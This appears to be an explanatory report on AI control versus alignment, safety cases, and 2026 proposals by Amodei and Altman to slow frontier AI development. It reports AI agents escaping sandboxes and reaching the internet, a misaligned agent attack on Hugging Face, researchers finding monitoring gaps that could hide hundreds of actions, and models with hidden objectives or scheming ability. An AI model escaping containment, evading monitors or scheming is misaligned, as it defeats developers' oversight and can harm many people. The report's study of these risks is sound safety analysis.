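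One commenter disputed the comparison between the two kinds of difficulty, arguing that training optimises a model directly for whatever the reward measures, so any flaw in the reward constantly works against alignment. Control only has to deal with the model itself, so the commenter thought that if models don't become aligned by default, alignment methods might fail well before control does. Nobody has the measurements to settle this, and the figures of 200 and 225 in the original post are illustrations.

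### Whether distrust could make models less trustworthy

Control might also make future models more adversarial, as a commenter on the 2026 comparison described. Developers treat today's models as untrusted adversaries, and accounts of this could end up in the next generation's training data. The new models might then associate being an AI assistant with being an adversary, and act like one when they get the chance. The idea is plausible enough to take seriously, since training on chosen documents helped give the model in Anthropic's blind auditing experiment its hidden objective.

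But the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, control halved q from 0.5 to 0.25. To bring the risk back to 0.1, distrust would have to double p from 0.2 to 0.4. There is no published evidence for or against an effect that large.

Critics of the charge replied that a model so easily influenced would be too fragile to be very useful, and that ordinary training would fix most of this behaviour directly. They also thought a model might only act out a cartoon version of misalignment, which would be less dangerous. The comparison countered that a model could equally play a very intelligent schemer trying to escape from control, but concluded that the charge was not strong enough to justify giving up on control. Developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest with models and making clear how likely they think misalignment is.

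One critic also objected on moral grounds, calling surveillance and forced labour for large numbers of misaligned AI systems a potential "moral horror". Supporters replied that the techniques they favour are objectionable only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI system's desire to take over. They also want developers to learn what models prefer and compensate the models for their work. Carlsmith discusses both blocking a model's routes to power and making good behaviour more attractive to it. Such deals might also improve the research by giving a misaligned model a reason to do its best, but they would work only if the model believed that people would keep their side.

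### Whether control is closer to certification

Control has some advantages as the basis for a certificate. Xu notes that established security professionals could assess the argument that comes with a good control proposal, whereas alignment has no comparable profession. Developers could also repeat the tests on the actual model in the setting where they plan to use it.

Control has not yet produced a demonstrated safety case either. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that other researchers had published a structure for arguing that control measures make it safe to deploy a possibly misaligned model, but that nobody had demonstrated such a case. They said this in passing, while reviewing related work.

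A 2025 safety case from Google DeepMind is a possible exception. In it, the company argues that its models cannot yet scheme in ways that could cause serious harm. Redwood treats a test of dangerous capabilities as the simplest kind of control test, one with no safeguards, so an argument from inability could count as a control case. But the argument no longer holds once models become capable of such scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review led by Stephen Barrett, also could not determine whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

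*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers how a customer might use such a case. In its example, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, on which it could build its own control argument, but Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers don't currently provide such safety cases.

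Anthropic came closest to trying the full argument on a commercial model. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Samuel Bowman said the company had hoped to defend Claude Opus 4 with three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. The first was becoming dubious, because without monitoring the model could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The second almost worked but could not exclude rare failures. Bowman said no frontier developer had all the infrastructure the third would need. Anthropic instead examined nine routes to catastrophe separately and combined whatever evidence applied to each.

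Outsiders have since begun to test such infrastructure. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and the later review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood found a gap that could have hidden hundreds of actions. These findings support the third premise, since people found the weaknesses without knowing any model's goals. They also show that developers had been relying on models whose safeguards had serious weaknesses. In August 2026, Anthropic still thought it only "somewhat likely" that its other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment, which falls far short of showing that q is below 5%.

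A control case has to meet the same timing condition as one based on alignment. Anthropic took about six months to produce its first report, and asked hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the report followed in the autumn, after people had already relied on the model for months. At recent rates, the length of tasks that models can handle nearly triples in half a year. Bowman expected later reports to take less time because they could reuse much of the work, but each new model can also find weaknesses that its predecessor couldn't.

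## Slowing capability growth to give alignment research more time

Developers who can't certify a model in time could also build it later, or wait longer before using it. In the timing condition, either delay makes R(C) later rather than making K(C) earlier.

Anthropic once committed to unilaterally pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled this back in February 2026. The revised policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This has some logic, since a developer that pauses alone may only let a less careful one get ahead, but it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is close.

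People inside the leading AI companies then began to call for slower progress. Employees published an open letter about pacing the frontier in July, and on 6 September Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Six days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6–12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers)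 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could neither act coherently as agents nor deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment risks in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and what he calls "operational excellence".

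Gaining a year or two would require a large slowdown if critical models are close. If they are c years away at today's pace, gaining d years means slowing to c/(c + d) of that pace. With c = 1, gaining one year requires slowing to half the current pace, and gaining two requires slowing to a third. Amodei nevertheless says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

He proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent employee-like access, including desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but a company has little reason to slow down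 if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles, but the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying that companies need neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

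### The proposed speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.
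- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to each company.
- A significantly more capable model could not contribute to research on future models for its first 60 to 90 days.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Suppose a new model lets a company do capability research f times as fast as the previous one. If the company has to keep using the old model for w days, it loses

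w × (1 − 1/f)

days of progress. With f = 1.5, a 90-day wait costs 30 days and a 14-day wait costs less than five. If the new model is vastly faster, the company loses nearly the whole waiting period. The rule therefore does fairly little at present but would matter much more if each model could quickly build the next. With a 90-day wait, there could be only about four such generations a year, compared with 26 if the wait were 14 days. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people, but could become able to do so in the near future.

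Anthropic is trying the 14-day version itself. During the wait, staff may still use the new model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. A wait that applies only to capability research raises alignment's relative speed, but someone has to decide which research falls into each category. Work that makes an agent more reliable on long tasks could fall into either, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to classify it as safety work.

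OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could loosen as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they think even a system designed to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. If they are right, certifying the most powerful systems as aligned would not be enough to ensure that people could control them.

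To set the limits, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes Pachocki's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay on the permitted side of a threshold while its models became considerably more capable.

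The main difference between the two proposals is that Amodei would leave the decision to the law, whereas Altman and Brockman would leave it to an agreement between companies. Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have already slowed some of their work.

| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
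|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | After the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than the two-week pause |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | From November to January | At least six weeks |
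| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it improves its safeguards against misuse |

OpenAI said in August that it had slowed down because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing models internally. It used the first pause largely to isolate its training systems better and monitor more of them, though it says it also strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. The second pause came after a research model escaped onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

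Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Amodei called it proactive and said the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

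These pauses cost money and are more than most critics would have predicted from the February revision, but they are short. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is about six weeks. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to release advanced models after their public calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggests that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't change R(C) if the company already relied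 on the model for its own research. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is more useful for this purpose than delaying a public launch.

### Whether extra time leads to certification

Researchers can do some of the work needed to certify a powerful model on models that already exist. The rest can begin only after somebody has trained the powerful one. Suppose the first part takes a years from today and the second takes b years. Developers train the model M years from today and then wait w years before relying on it. The certificate is ready in time only if

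a + b ≤ M + w and b ≤ w.

Slower capability growth raises M, which helps with the first condition but not the second. If a = 3, b = 0.25 and M = 2, the certificate arrives 15 months after the model. Slowing growth so that the model takes three years reduces the gap to three months. Delaying the model further doesn't shorten the gap, because the last three months of work can't start without the model, and the developer has to leave it unused for that long.

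A 14-day wait would be too short in this example, but 90 days would be roughly enough. In practice, even 90 days may be too short, since Anthropic took about six months to produce its first misalignment risk report on Claude Opus 4. The proposed waits also apply only to using a new model for research on future models, so a company could rely on it for other work in the meantime.

Amodei in effect argues that almost all the useful work in 2023 belonged to b, because the available models were too weak to study, and that much of it now belongs to a. Much of the missing evidence does seem to belong to a. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for a more capable model to measure the J-lens's error rates, run Hubinger's small experiments on long tasks or test reviewers with planted errors, and the staff Anthropic is moving could help.

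The bacteria comparison also weakens his case. Today's models may be just as poor a guide to models that people can't understand, which is where the problems Hubinger considers hardest begin. In that case, a long pause at today's level would give researchers excellent knowledge of systems that lack the most dangerous properties. *The Checklist*, an earlier essay from Anthropic, similarly argues for staying close to the frontier because the company's safety work depends largely on access to the newest technology. Access does matter, but it doesn't justify moving quickly. A developer can study a stronger model for a long time before relying on it, and smaller steps between models would make it easier to notice which methods stop working.

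A year or two may also be too short. Amodei's April 2025 estimates imply that reliable interpretability could arrive three to nine years after the models that most need it. An extra year or two would still leave a gap of one to eight years, unless AI greatly sped up the research. A 2025 essay, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, and whether Anthropic is prepared for pauses of 10 years or more. Nobody has shown that the work is that serial, but if it is, neither a modest slowdown nor a large number of automated researchers would be enough.

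### Objections from people who take the risk seriously

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but rejects the view of alignment behind it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that developers' mistakes can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he argues that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company could follow all its procedures perfectly and still build one that it can't control.

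The way companies have used the pauses so far partly supports this criticism. Most of the results they have reported are improvements in security and monitoring, which help with control but provide little evidence of whether a model is aligned. In fairness to Amodei, the immediate problem in 2026 was that agents kept escaping, and his list of uses for the extra time includes alignment and interpretability research. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

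Mowshowitz also objects to Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and pressures other companies to copy its safety practices. As evidence for the strategy, Amodei says that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the strategy speeds up the race while spreading safeguards that won't be sufficient.

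Barak doubts that a pause is feasible, or that people would use it well. The pauses of 2026 show that pausing for weeks is feasible, but not that a longer pause is. His second doubt is harder to dismiss, because time alone doesn't provide the people or computing power for the many experiments he thinks alignment needs. During a slowdown, AI developers would have to move both from capability research to alignment. Anthropic has started moving staff, but it hasn't yet shown what this will produce.

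### Opposition in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance and preserve American dominance.

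The Chinese objection has some basis, because Amodei's plan combines an offer to negotiate with tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. He argues that these restrictions make slowing down possible. US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

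Amodei expects that if the United States widens its lead over China in the next three to five years, both sides will have more room to negotiate. That may be too late, since he himself worries about what a swarm of AI agents could do within a year. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei's more immediate reply, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

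Both governments have since accepted smaller steps. In late September, the White House announced an incident hotline with China, and Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies under which the companies would police themselves. Neither limits the pace of development. Amodei suggests starting with narrow international agreements, such as required tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps agreeing later on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.
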